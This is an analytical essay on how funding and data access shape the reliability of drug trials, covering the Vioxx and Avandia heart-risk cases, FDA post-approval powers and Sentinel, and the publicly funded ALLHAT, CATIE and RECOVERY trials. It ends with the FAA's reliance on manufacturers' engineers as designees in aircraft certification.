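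Industry-funded trials did as well as the trials they were compared with, or better, on these measures of quality. The industry-funded hand surgery trials followed CONSORT, the standard checklist for reporting a trial, in 56 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for trials without any funding. Cochrane's reviewers found satisfactory blinding more often in industry studies than in others, and no difference in how researchers allocated patients or followed them up. A university trial is free of the manufacturer's motive for distorting results, but it may be badly reported, and its researchers may want an interesting result to advance their careers. Replacing industry funding would also be expensive. An average late-stage trial costs about $35 million, and by one estimate that Oostrom cites, industry funds 70 per cent of trials. Governments do pay for some large drug trials, such as ALLHAT,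 CATIE and RECOVERY.

Researchers have also tried to make like-for-like comparisons beyond psychiatry, using trials of the same treatment for the same condition within a single meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of similar trials). They calculate a ratio of odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that commercially funded trials showed a larger benefit. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight such studies covering 2,725 trials and found a ratio of 0.95. The interval ran from 0.85 to 1.06, which includes the possibility of no difference by funding.

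A larger project called COMFIT, from the same research centre in Denmark, has assembled 4,936 trials from 554 meta-analyses. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, which Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues presented at a conference on peer review, reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.84 to 0.96. That ratio is based only on the largest contributing study, which supplied about a fifth of the data, and the team did not intend it as the main analysis. Cochrane Denmark and CEBMO's *Annual Report 2025* still listed the main COMFIT publication as expected in 2026. If the ratio holds up, the average distortion across medicine is real but fairly modest. Oostrom's larger estimate may partly reflect the subjective scales that psychiatrists use, which leave more room for judgment than a laboratory test.

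The 2023 analysis also grouped its studies by what they measured. In those that recorded only whether a company paid, the ratio was 1.06, with no sign of exaggeration. In those that assessed the risk that the funder influenced the trial, it was 0.88, and the interval excluded 1. The team planned this comparison in advance but asks for confirmation because there were only eight studies. If the result holds, a company's money does less harm than its control over the design, analysis and report. The antibody trials offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. Conclusions were favourable in 81 per cent of the papers where the sponsor held the data and publishing rights and in 64 per cent of those where it did not, a difference that Ornelas and colleagues could not distinguish from chance.

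Companies are often involved in the trials that doctors are most likely to hear about. Among 600 of the most-cited trials published after 2018, 68 per cent had industry funding, 59 per cent had authors from industry and 47 per cent involved industry analysts, according to Scimex's *Industry funding common in recent influential clinical trials*. In The Scientist's *Industry Partners Extensively Involved in Trials They Fund*, only a third of 80 academics who had led trials said that academics alone had the final say on the design. Most considered working with companies beneficial, though some reported a loss of academic freedom. Readers can now find out more often who did what, because the current CONSORT reporting checklist asks authors to state the funder's role. One of the model answers in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* comes from a trial in which the funder, Merck, took part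 in the design, data collection, analysis, interpretation and writing.

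## Vioxx and Avandia: heart risks found after approval

The antidepressant studies mostly measured how much a sponsor's money and choices inflate a drug's benefits, but rare harms are harder to detect. A trial with a few hundred patients can show that a drug relieves pain, but it will usually miss a few extra heart attacks per thousand patients, so regulators approve drugs without knowing all their risks. The painkiller Vioxx and the diabetes drug Avandia both went on sale in the United States in 1999, and both were later suspected of causing heart attacks. Their makers had run the most important trials and held the records. Later evidence supported the suspicion about Vioxx but only part of the one about Avandia.

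### Vioxx and the VIGOR trial

Older painkillers such as naproxen block two enzymes. COX-2 produces pain and inflammation, while COX-1 protects the stomach lining and helps blood platelets clump. Merck developed Vioxx (rofecoxib) to relieve pain while causing fewer ulcers, by blocking COX-2 but not COX-1.

Merck tested this in VIGOR, a trial of 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. About half took Vioxx, at twice the highest dose the FDA had approved for long-term use, and the rest took a standard dose of naproxen. In November 2000, *Comparison of Upper Gastrointestinal Toxicity of Rofecoxib and Naproxen*, by Bombardier, Laine and colleagues, reported that 56 patients on Vioxx and 121 on naproxen had an ulcer, a bleed or a similar problem in the stomach or upper gut over about nine months.

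Heart attacks, by contrast, were more common on Vioxx, affecting 0.4 per cent of patients compared with 0.1 per cent on naproxen. The article presented this as a lower risk on naproxen (a relative risk of 0.2) rather than a higher risk on Vioxx. Both descriptions fit the same figures, but the article's wording implies that naproxen prevents heart attacks. Primary Care Notebook's *VIGOR study* gives the rates for all serious clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, as 1.67 per 100 patient-years on Vioxx and 0.70 on naproxen. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

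Merck argued that naproxen was protecting patients' hearts, much as aspirin does, which was plausible because naproxen also acts on platelets. The trial's designers had foreseen that patients on older painkillers might have fewer clots, and independent committees assessed heart problems, although the trial plan included no separate analysis of these problems. But no patient in VIGOR took a placebo, so harm from Vioxx would explain the result just as well. Merck took the finding seriously enough to tell the doctors running its other trials that patients could now take low-dose aspirin.

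In public, Merck was more confident. The cardiologist Topol (2004), in *Failing the Public Health*, accused the company of sponsoring countless educational meetings to persuade doctors that Vioxx did not harm the heart. The FDA put the VIGOR results before an advisory committee in February 2001, while Merck was seeking approval of Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis. Berman (2021), in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, reconstructs this period from Merck's internal e-mails. The FDA added the heart findings to Vioxx's label in 2002 but left the drug on sale.

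### Three missing heart attacks

The VIGOR article left out three heart attacks, all in patients on Vioxx. The journal that had printed it published the corrected figures in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005).

| Patients | Heart attacks, Vioxx v naproxen, as first submitted | With the three added | Relative risk, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 17 v 4 | 20 v 4 | 4.25, then 5.00 |
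| Those who should have been on aspirin for their hearts | 8 v 0 | 8 v 0 | Not calculable |
| The rest | 9 v 4 | 12 v 4 | 2.25, then 3.00 |

The three cases barely change the overall result, but they weaken a reassuring argument in the article. Bombardier and colleagues had written that the difference was not significant among patients who did not need aspirin, which suggested that most people could take Vioxx without worrying. With the extra cases, the estimated risk in this group was three times as high on Vioxx, though the difference was still just short of conventional significance (confidence interval 0.91 to 12.78).

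The journal's editors had seen the higher count in 2001, when the FDA made updated data public, and assumed that the three additional heart attacks had happened too late to be included in the article. Then a memorandum that lawyers obtained by subpoena showed that at least two of the authors had known about them four and a half months before publication. A computer disk showed that someone had also deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before its first submission. The authors replied that the three heart attacks happened after a cut-off date they had set in advance.

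Other researchers had used the FDA's posting much sooner. In August 2001 Topol and two colleagues at the Cleveland Clinic, including the cardiologist Steven Nissen, drew on it to argue that drugs like Vioxx might raise the risk of heart attacks, and called for a trial designed to test this.

### The end of Vioxx

David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, studied the question using records from Kaiser Permanente, a large American health insurer that also runs hospitals, instead of the company's trials. His team identified members who had suffered a heart attack or sudden cardiac death, matched them with similar members who had not, and checked which painkillers each had been taking. In August 2004 he reported that high doses of Vioxx carried roughly three times the usual risk. This method is weaker than a randomised trial, because people who need high doses of a painkiller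 may be sicker to begin with. Graham later told a Senate committee that his superiors had pressed him to soften his conclusions.

A month later Merck had an answer from its own trial, APPROVe, which was testing whether Vioxx stopped bowel polyps from coming back. The trial compared the ordinary 25 mg dose with a placebo in 2,586 people, and an outside committee that did not know who was taking the drug judged each possible clotting event. *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) reports confirmed events in 46 patients on Vioxx and 26 on placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. That is about seven extra events for every 1,000 people treated for a year. Heart attacks accounted for much of the difference, with 21 on Vioxx and 9 on placebo. Each group had ten deaths. The event rates diverged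 only after 18 months, which helps explain why shorter trials had missed the risk.

Because this trial compared Vioxx with a placebo, Merck could no longer attribute the difference in heart risk to a protective effect of naproxen. The company stopped the trial on 30 September 2004, about two months early, on the advice of the outside safety board and the trial's steering committee, and withdrew the drug worldwide.

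Merck's own trials gave the first clear warning about Vioxx and later led to its withdrawal. Topol was somewhat unfair to Merck in writing that the discovery came "only by happenstance", from a polyp trial that excluded people with heart disease. The trial's planned safety assessment included counting heart problems, and 9 per cent of the Vioxx group had a history of symptomatic disease of the arteries. But in the more than four years after VIGOR, Merck did not complete any trial whose main purpose was to settle the heart question.

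*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, published in *The Lancet* a few weeks after the withdrawal, examined how early the evidence of harm was strong enough to act on. It used cumulative meta-analysis, adding trials in order of date and recalculating the result after each one. By the end of 2000, with 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, the relative risk of heart attack on Vioxx was 2.30 (confidence interval 1.22 to 4.33), and another year of trials hardly changed it. The paper also pooled observational studies of naproxen and estimated that the drug cut heart attacks by about 14 per cent, whereas Merck's explanation of VIGOR required a cut of roughly 80 per cent. It concluded that Vioxx should have been withdrawn several years earlier.

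This is good evidence against the naproxen theory but weaker evidence about what a reasonable company would have concluded in 2000. VIGOR probably supplied nearly half of the 52 heart attacks, so the pooled figure depended heavily on the trial whose meaning was in dispute. The researchers found little sign that the risk depended on the comparison drug, but a test based on so few events could easily miss a real difference. Bresalier and colleagues, some of whom worked for Merck, pointed out that earlier pooled trials had shown no significant difference between Vioxx and placebo.

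### Avandia: an alarm that only partly held up

The case against Avandia (rosiglitazone) began with a 2004 lawsuit over paroxetine, an antidepressant. New York's attorney general accused GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), which made both drugs, of hiding unfavourable trials of paroxetine in children. To settle the suit, GSK agreed to post summaries of its trial results online, including those for Avandia.

Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski searched this register, the published literature and the FDA's website for trials of Avandia. They considered 116 trials and kept the 42 that lasted more than 24 weeks, had a randomised comparison group and recorded heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths. In May 2007, *Effect of rosiglitazone on the risk of myocardial infarction and death* (Nissen and Wolski, 2007) reported that the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher on Avandia (odds ratio 1.43).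 The odds of cardiovascular death were 64 per cent higher (odds ratio 1.64), a result just short of statistical significance.

The evidence was weaker than the headlines suggested. About 0.6 per cent of patients had a heart attack, according to NEJM Clinician (2007), so an increase of 43 per cent amounts to two or three extra cases per thousand. The confidence interval put the increase between 3 and 98 per cent, and classifying a handful of cases differently could have erased it. Most of the trials were designed to measure blood sugar, and their staff had no strong reason to record heart attacks carefully. The statistical method also gave no weight to trials in which nobody had a heart attack.

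Nissen and Wolski also complained that the FDA approved diabetes drugs for lowering blood sugar, a surrogate outcome, without requiring companies to show that the drugs prevented heart attacks, a common cause of death in people with diabetes. This complaint did not depend on the exact size of Avandia's heart risk. In 2008 the agency began asking makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out a large increase in heart risk.

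In 2010 Nissen and Wolski updated their analysis to 56 trials and 35,531 patients. The increase in heart attacks was now 28 to 39 per cent, depending on the method, and the result was similar when they included trials with no heart events. But cardiovascular deaths were no longer higher. Medical Xpress (2010) quotes them as saying that the FDA and Avandia's maker, GSK, had found an increased risk of heart attack in their own meta-analyses. In September 2010 the FDA restricted Avandia to patients who could not control their blood sugar with other drugs, and European regulators suspended it.

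GSK's main defence was RECORD, its own large trial of heart outcomes, which had shown no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions. RECORD was open-label, so patients and doctors knew who was taking Avandia. A doctor's opinion of the drug could therefore influence which chest pains the doctor reported as possible heart attacks. Thomas Marciniak, an FDA reviewer, read case files in 2010 and argued that the trial had mishandled events in ways that favoured the drug.

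The FDA then had GSK commission an independent re-adjudication of the trial. A team at Duke University went back to the original patient records and, without knowing which drug each patient had taken, decided afresh whether each event was a heart attack, a stroke or a cardiovascular death. The team reached much the same result as the original trial. In November 2013 the FDA lifted most of its restrictions on Avandia.

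Marciniak still disagreed, and he had a reasonable point, because new judges can do little about events that the trial's staff never recorded. RECORD also had too few heart attacks to rule out a moderate increase. The 2007 alarm is therefore better described as unconfirmed than refuted. Nobody seriously disputes that Avandia raises the risk of heart failure, which is a different condition from a heart attack.

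### When outsiders could check

Outsiders could check some claims about Vioxx and Avandia within months and others only after years. Access to the data better explains this difference than who ran the trials, because the manufacturers, Merck and GSK, ran the most important ones in both cases. Readers of the VIGOR article could not have spotted the three missing heart attacks until the FDA posted its figures, and the deleted heart data came out only through a subpoena. Nissen and Wolski could examine Avandia's heart risks without legal powers because GSK had posted its trial summaries.

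Nissen and Wolski had only trial summaries, which were enough to raise an alarm about Avandia but not to settle the question, because they could not look up individual patients to check whether a reported heart attack was genuine. The Duke team had the patient records, so it could check.

A regulator with access to safety data may still not act on it. The FDA had the full VIGOR count by early 2001 and left Vioxx on the market until Merck withdrew it. Data access is also little help if nobody has run the right trial. VIGOR had no placebo group, so outsiders could not use its data to compare Vioxx with a placebo.

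### What Congress added in 2007

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 gave the agency some of the powers it had lacked in the Vioxx case. The FDA can now order a company to study a safety concern after approval, to change the drug's label, or to follow a plan for managing a serious risk (Racoosin 2025). The law also requires companies to post many trial results, which GSK had been doing only because of its settlement.

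Under these powers the company usually still does the research, but it no longer decides whether the research happens. Racoosin gives the example of drugs that help people stop smoking, which doctors feared might cause psychiatric problems. The FDA required the makers of Chantix and Zyban to run a large trial. The trial found no significant increase in serious psychiatric problems, and the agency removed its strongest warning from the drugs in 2016.

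Congress also told the FDA to set up its own system for finding risks after approval. The FDA launched the Sentinel Initiative in 2008, ran a pilot called Mini-Sentinel, and began running the full system in 2016. Sentinel works much as Graham's study did, but on a far larger scale. Insurers and health systems such as Aetna, Humana and Kaiser Permanente keep their own records but convert them to a common format. When the FDA wants to know, for example, whether a drug causes serious infections, analysts run standard programs on each partner's data and combine the results. The manufacturer supplies no data and does none of the analysis. The FDA sets the priorities, requests each project and reviews the work, according to the Sentinel Initiative.

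By April 2024 Sentinel covered 128.7 million people whose records were still accumulating, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System* (2025). Between 2022 and 2024 the FDA used it to investigate 11 new safety signals. One investigation followed a published report of dangerously low blood sugar in an infant taking a beta-blocker. The agency checked how often this happened in children on such drugs, then approved new label warnings.

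The FDA can order a company to do a study only after deciding that neither the side-effect reports it receives nor Sentinel can answer the question. From 2016 to 2024 it judged Sentinel inadequate for 333 of 579 safety concerns, so in many cases the next step is still a company study. The FDA attributes most of these failures to gaps in its methods and in insurance claims, which show that a patient saw a doctor or filled a prescription but often not the test results or the severity of the illness. Newer data that link claims to medical records may help.

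Most of Sentinel's results have not led to action against a drug. The FDA counted 784 completed analyses since 2016, which contributed to 12 label changes and one product withdrawal. The other analyses can still be useful, since a finding that a drug is safe helps patients who depend on it.

The fees that drug companies pay the FDA help support Sentinel. In negotiations over the next five-year fee agreement, the FDA proposed to maintain Sentinel without expanding it and asked for continued industry support. The companies asked for more transparency and for access to Sentinel's data, whereas the usual complaint is that companies hold the records. In January 2026, according to the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026), the two sides discussed letting companies submit ideas for safety studies. The agency published the proposed agreement, which covers fiscal years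 2028 to 2032, in August 2026. Mondaq's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) notes that the FDA's authority to collect the fees expires in September 2027, so Congress must pass a new law before then for the fees to continue.

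## ALLHAT, CATIE and RECOVERY: drug trials paid for by the public

In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order a company to study a suspected danger in its own drug. That power does little to produce studies that would help patients and doctors but that no company has a financial reason to run.

If a company tests a new drug against an old, cheap one for the same condition, the trial may well end in a tie, and doctors would then have no reason to prescribe the more expensive drug. If an old drug might also work for another disease, its makers have little reason to prove it. Once the patent has expired, any manufacturer can sell the drug, so the firm that paid for the trial would share the extra sales with its rivals. Companies have even less reason to study when patients can safely stop taking a drug, since a good result means fewer sales. They do compare drugs when it can win them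 customers, as Wyeth did when it tested Effexor against Prozac. But governments pay for a lot of medicines and have their own reasons to want answers to the questions companies tend not to study. ALLHAT, CATIE and RECOVERY all tested an old drug, though none of them tested stopping treatment.

### ALLHAT: a diuretic against newer blood pressure drugs

Diuretics, which make the body pass more salt and water, are among the older and cheaper drugs for high blood pressure. Between 1982 and 1992 their share of American blood pressure prescriptions fell from 56 to 27 per cent as doctors moved to newer drugs. Placebo-controlled trials had shown that two of the newer classes, calcium channel blockers and ACE inhibitors, prevented cardiovascular disease, but had not tested whether they did so better than a diuretic. *Major Outcomes in High-Risk Hypertensive Patients Randomized to Angiotensin-Converting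 Enzyme Inhibitor* (Furberg, Wright and colleagues, 2002) cites an estimate that the American health system would have saved $3.1 billion on drugs if doctors had kept prescribing as they did in 1982.

The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), one of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), started ALLHAT in 1994 to compare drugs for high blood pressure. The researchers recruited 33,357 people aged 55 or over who had high blood pressure and at least one other risk factor for heart disease. They randomly assigned each person to the diuretic chlorthalidone, the calcium channel blocker amlodipine or the ACE inhibitor lisinopril, all in identical-looking capsules, and followed them for 4.9 years on average.

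| Patients affected within six years | Chlorthalidone | Amlodipine | Lisinopril |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack or death from coronary heart disease (main outcome) | 11.5% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Heart failure | 7.7% | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| Stroke | 5.6% | 5.4% | 6.3% |

The three drugs did about equally well on the main outcome. Heart failure was 38 per cent more common on amlodipine than on the diuretic, and 19 per cent more common on lisinopril. Strokes were 15 per cent more common on lisinopril than on the diuretic. The small difference in strokes between amlodipine and the diuretic could easily be chance. According to NHLBI's *Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT)*, the trial began with a fourth drug, doxazosin, but researchers stopped that part early because patients on it had much more heart failure. Including those patients, the trial had more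 than 42,000 participants. The team concluded that most people with high blood pressure should start on a diuretic.

The treatments did not lower blood pressure equally, so critics could object that the comparison was uneven. Systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) was about 2 mm Hg higher on lisinopril than on the diuretic, and 4 mm Hg higher among black patients. Doctors could add a second drug, but the trial steered them away from adding a diuretic to lisinopril. Furberg and colleagues accept that this made the lisinopril treatment "somewhat artificial", but reply that average pressure was well below the target in every group, and that a gap of 2 to 3 mm Hg would explain only a 6 to 12 per cent difference in strokes. I find this only half convincing for strokes on lisinopril, since 12 per cent is close to the 15 per cent excess in the trial. It is much more convincing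 for heart failure on amlodipine, where the pressure gap was 0.8 mm Hg and the excess was 38 per cent.

However, the recommendation holds even if the diuretic is only as good as the other drugs, because it is cheaper. *Diuretics are still the preferred initial drugs for high blood pressure*, published in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine* in 2003, points out that chlorthalidone was at least equivalent to amlodipine and lisinopril on every outcome measured. More patients on the diuretic developed diabetes. This did not lead to more heart disease during the trial, but it might have done so later.

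ALLHAT also tested a cholesterol drug, pravastatin, in more than 10,000 of the same patients, but this part of the trial was much less useful. While it ran, other research persuaded doctors that such drugs worked, and about 30 per cent of the comparison group ended up taking one. The two groups had similar death rates, but because so many of the comparison group took these drugs, that is weak evidence about whether pravastatin works. When a trial takes eight years, doctors may make up their minds about a treatment before the results arrive.

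### CATIE: an old antipsychotic against newer ones

By the early 2000s, newer antipsychotics had about 90 per cent of the American market, although the evidence that they worked better than older ones was patchy. MDedge's *CATIE’s surprises* reports that the trials behind their approval usually lasted six weeks, while people with schizophrenia may take these drugs for years.

The US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), another part of the NIH, started CATIE to compare the drugs over a longer period. It put the trial plan out for public comment and had scientists, health administrators and consumer advocates criticise it. For the double-blind trial, researchers enrolled 1,493 patients at 57 American sites between 2001 and 2004 and randomly assigned them to the old drug perphenazine or to one of the newer drugs olanzapine (Zyprexa), quetiapine (Seroquel), risperidone (Risperdal) and,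 from 2002, ziprasidone (Geodon).

CATIE's main outcome was how long patients stayed on their drug, for up to 18 months, before they or their doctors stopped it for any reason. This measure is crude but sensible, because it reflects both benefits and side effects. Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues (2005), in *Effectiveness of Antipsychotic Drugs in Patients with Chronic Schizophrenia*, report that 74 per cent of patients stopped early. The figure was 64 per cent for olanzapine, 74 for risperidone, 75 for perphenazine, 79 for ziprasidone and 82 for quetiapine.

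Perphenazine therefore did about as well as three of the four newer drugs. Patients stayed on olanzapine longer, but its lead over perphenazine was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons. Olanzapine also caused the most weight gain. About 30 per cent of patients on it gained more than 7 per cent of their body weight, compared with 12 per cent on perphenazine. However, 8 per cent of perphenazine patients stopped treatment because of movement problems such as stiffness or tremor, compared with 2 to 4 per cent on the newer drugs. The trial had only a 76 per cent chance of detecting a 12-point difference from perphenazine, so it could have missed a modest advantage for one of the newer drugs.

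Most of the criticism concerns doses. The average olanzapine dose was 20.1 mg a day, while the licensed range in Britain is 5 to 20 mg, as Primary Care Notebook points out, so the trial may have favoured olanzapine. The approved doses of the other drugs may also have been too low to work best. Lieberman and colleagues reply that they took the ranges from the manufacturers and from ordinary practice, and that American doctors prescribed similar amounts. Their figures support this for risperidone, at 3.9 mg in the trial and 3.8 mg in practice, but not for olanzapine, which doctors typically prescribed at 14 mg. I therefore trust CATIE's comparison of perphenazine with risperidone more than its finding that olanzapine did better than the other drugs.

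The dose of perphenazine, an older antipsychotic, was deliberately low in CATIE. Earlier trials may have made older drugs look worse by using doses high enough to cause movement problems, which is one way a sponsor can favour a new drug.

Another weakness is that the researchers did not give perphenazine to the 231 patients who already had tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that older antipsychotics can cause. They left these patients out of every comparison with perphenazine, which kept the comparisons fair, but the results may not apply to such patients. *What CATIE Found* (Swartz, Stroup and colleagues, 2008) also describes perphenazine as a proxy for the older drugs in general, and one drug can't represent a whole class perfectly.

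### RECOVERY: a cheap steroid for COVID-19

Dexamethasone is an old, cheap steroid that suppresses the immune system. When COVID-19 arrived, doctors disagreed about whether steroids would help, and many guidelines advised against them. The University of Oxford set up RECOVERY in March 2020 to test dexamethasone and several other treatments at once in British hospitals. Staff at 176 National Health Service (NHS) organisations used a website to assign patients at random to usual care, alone or with one of the treatments. They filled in one short follow-up form per patient, and the researchers got the rest of the data from existing health records. By June 8 they had enrolled 11,303 people, about one in ten COVID-19 patients in British hospitals.

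Horby, Lim and colleagues (2021) compared 2,104 patients on dexamethasone with 4,321 on usual care alone. Within 28 days, 22.9 per cent of the dexamethasone group and 25.7 per cent of the usual care group had died. The benefit was greatest for the sickest patients.

| Help with breathing at the start | Died on dexamethasone | Died on usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
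| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |

The increase among patients who needed no help with breathing may be due to chance, but it is no reason to treat them. The team announced the result on June 16, less than 100 days after first drafting the trial plan, and British hospitals adopted the treatment the same day.

Doctors and patients in RECOVERY knew who was getting dexamethasone, a weakness the trial shared with GSK's RECORD trial of Avandia. This matters much less when the outcome is death, though knowing this could still have led doctors to change patients' other care.

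The other criticism is that the researchers changed their analysis late. Patients in the dexamethasone group happened to be 1.1 years older on average, and the team decided to adjust for age only after noticing this. With the adjustment, dexamethasone cut the death rate by 17 per cent. The team also published the unadjusted results, and the raw counts give a reduction of about 11 per cent. If the drug had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that big in roughly one in 70 trials, so the adjustment changes the estimated size of the benefit but not the finding that the drug reduces deaths. A later analysis that combined RECOVERY with six other trials in critically ill patients also found that steroids reduced deaths.

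### Who paid and who held the data

Companies gave drugs to all three trials, but none of them controlled the results.

| | ALLHAT | CATIE | RECOVERY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | NHLBI, with some money from Pfizer | NIMH, with support from the Foundation of Hope | Britain's Medical Research Council and National Institute for Health Research, with the charity Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and others |
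| Drugs | Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Bristol-Myers Squibb | The drugs' makers | The NHS for dexamethasone; Roche, AbbVie and Regeneron for some other treatments |
| Data | A trials centre led from the University of Texas, with the NHLBI | The researchers; the companies took no part in the analysis | The trial team at Oxford |

Pfizer helped to pay for ALLHAT, which favoured a cheap diuretic over two of Pfizer's own drugs, amlodipine and doxazosin. The NHLBI took part in collecting and analysing the data and in deciding to publish. One trial proves little, but ALLHAT fits the earlier evidence that a company does less harm by funding a trial than by controlling it.

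The companies whose drugs CATIE tested also advised on the doses of their own drugs, so Eli Lilly had a say in how much olanzapine patients received. Many of the researchers on ALLHAT and CATIE had taken grants or consulting fees from companies whose drugs they were testing. Public money does not remove these ties. Other researchers can apply for RECOVERY's data, so outsiders can check at least some of its work.

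### Italy's levy on drug promotion

These trials each depended on a government agency deciding to fund them. Italy has a more permanent arrangement, a levy on drug companies' promotional spending. The national medicines agency, AIFA, uses a share of the money for independent research by public and non-profit institutions. AIFA's *Independent clinical research* puts the levy at 5 per cent and lists comparisons between medicines and studies of drugs for rare diseases among the work supported. The rate has since risen, and under AIFA's *Self-certification and 7% contribution*, companies had to pay 7 per cent of their 2024 promotional spending, excluding staff costs, by the end of April 2025.

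The companies pay for the studies but don't run them, which should weaken the usual pressure to please the sponsor. Promotional spending is an odd tax base for research, though, because the fund shrinks when companies advertise less, even if independent trials are needed just as much.

Only a share of the levy goes to research, so the levy rate does not indicate the size of the research programme. Trial counts give a rough idea of how far independent research lags behind company research. By the agency's figures, companies sponsored 505 of the 611 trials that Italy approved in 2023, and hospitals, universities and other non-profit bodies sponsored the other 106. The levy paid for some non-profit research, but not necessarily for all of those 106 trials. Italy also charges non-commercial sponsors no application fee, according to ACT EU, a European programme to improve clinical trials.

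Paying for a study does not guarantee a result. The Italian health foundation GIMBE evaluated the levy programme and counted as waste any money spent on studies that researchers abandoned, or finished but never published, since these gave other scientists nothing. The preliminary figures caused a row. Speaking for the foundation in its *La ricerca indipendente* (2016), Cartabellotta said that GIMBE had never questioned the need for the programme, which had been interrupted, and wanted to help improve it when it resumed.

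### When a government withdraws the money

The NIH, which paid for ALLHAT and CATIE, cut about $3.8 billion in grants to American institutions in 2025. Axios' *NIH cuts impacted 74,000 clinical trial patients* (2025) reports that many of the grants were for research related to diversity, equity and inclusion. Vishal Patel, Anupam Jena and colleagues at Harvard found that 383 of the 11,008 trials with NIH funding between February 28 and August 15, or about one in 30, lost a grant.

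HealthDay (2025) explains that the widely quoted figure of more than 74,000 affected participants covers only trials that had finished recruiting but were still running, whose 74,311 participants may have been receiving treatment. CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, counts 43 such trials, so they averaged about 1,700 people each. The typical affected trial planned to enrol about 105, so a few very large trials probably account for most of the total. The figure leaves out people in the 35 per cent of affected trials that were still recruiting. Another 36 per cent had already finished, so losing the grant could no longer interrupt anyone's treatment, though it might still stop researchers from analysing or publishing the results.

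Jena told Axios that the cuts broke a commitment to the patients who had volunteered. Some of the grants have since resumed while lawsuits continue, according to AONL's *Thousands affected by cuts to NIH-funded clinical trials* (2025). The Harvard team studied only NIH trials, so we can't tell from its count whether company trials are safer from sudden cancellation.

The cuts ended funding for about 14 per cent of infectious disease trials, compared with about 2 per cent of those in neurology and reproductive health. *Clinical trials affected by research grant terminations* (JAMA Internal Medicine, 2025) reports that trials of prevention and behaviour change were also hit disproportionately. A company with a drug to sell has little reason to take over a trial of behaviour change, so if the public funder withdraws, the research may not happen.

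## Aircraft designees: why regulators rely on the manufacturer's engineers

The ALLHAT researchers could compare blood pressure drugs by counting heart attacks, without knowing how any company had made its drug. Nobody can test a new airliner by counting catastrophic system failures, because under FAA guidance these should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours, far more than any manufacturer can fly before it sells the first aircraft. The evidence for a new design therefore comes from calculations, laboratory tests and a limited amount of flying. In the United States, the person who judges whether that evidence is good enough often works for the manufacturer.

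### How an airliner gets its certificates

Under American rules, the manufacturer must show that its design meets the requirements, and the FAA must find that it does. This process usually takes five to eight years, according to the Special Committee (2020), a panel of five aviation safety experts that the Secretary of Transportation appointed after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

The manufacturer first briefs the FAA on the design, especially anything unusual about it, and then applies for a certificate. The two sides agree on the certification basis, the list of rules the aircraft must meet. If no existing rule covers a new feature, the FAA writes a special condition, a rule for that one design. The manufacturer then drafts a certification plan for showing that the aircraft meets each rule, whether by calculation, inspection, laboratory test or flight test.

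Before a test, an inspector checks that the part on the test rig matches the drawings. The manufacturer runs the tests and analyses, and someone acting for the FAA reviews the evidence and makes a finding of compliance. FAA pilots fly the aircraft to check the manufacturer's data. The manufacturer signs a statement that it has met all the requirements, and a final board confirms that nothing in the plan is missing before the FAA issues the type certificate.

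The regulator issues a type certificate for the design, then a production certificate that allows the manufacturer to build copies, and finally an airworthiness certificate for each finished aircraft. The production certificate depends on the manufacturer's factory and quality controls.

Most delegation happens at the finding stage. Suppose a Boeing engineer calculates that a bracket in the wing will bear its load. A second Boeing engineer, whom the FAA has authorised as a designee, can review the calculation and find that the bracket complies. The second engineer legally represents the FAA when doing this, although Boeing pays them both.

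| Step | What the manufacturer does | Who acts for the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the rules | Proposes a list | FAA staff, who alone can grant exemptions or write special conditions |
| Certification plan | Writes it | FAA staff, who decide which findings to keep |
| Inspections and tests | Builds the parts and runs the tests | FAA staff or designees |
| Findings of compliance | Submits the evidence | FAA staff for unproven technology, designees for much of the rest |
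| Flight tests | Flies its own tests first | FAA pilots, who may leave some tests to designees |
| Type certificate | Signs a statement of compliance | FAA |
| Airworthiness certificate | Presents each finished aircraft | FAA staff or designees |

The FAA decides which findings to delegate according to risk and how much it trusts the manufacturer, and it usually delegates more of them as a project goes on. Congress's auditors estimated in 1993 that designees carried out 90 to 95 per cent of the regulatory work (cited in Downer, 2009, *Watching the Watchmaker*).

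### From individual designees to company units

The first designees, in 1927, were doctors who examined pilots. After a 1938 law brought private citizens into certification, the government began appointing engineers and factory inspectors too. A designated engineering representative typically has 15 to 20 years' experience and a senior technical job at the manufacturer. The manufacturer usually nominates the engineer, but the FAA makes the appointment and assigns an adviser to review the engineer's work.

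Congress had doubts about the arrangement in 1973, when Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "it appears the regulated are regulating themselves". The chairman of the NTSB, which investigates crashes, replied that the problems his agency had seen generally came from how the FAA ran delegation, not from the idea itself. The system stayed as it was and grew quickly. According to Downer, the number of designees under the FAA's two main certification branches rose by 330 per cent between 1980 and 1992, while the FAA's certification staff grew by 31 per cent. The number of designees per FAA employee rose from about three to eleven over the same period.

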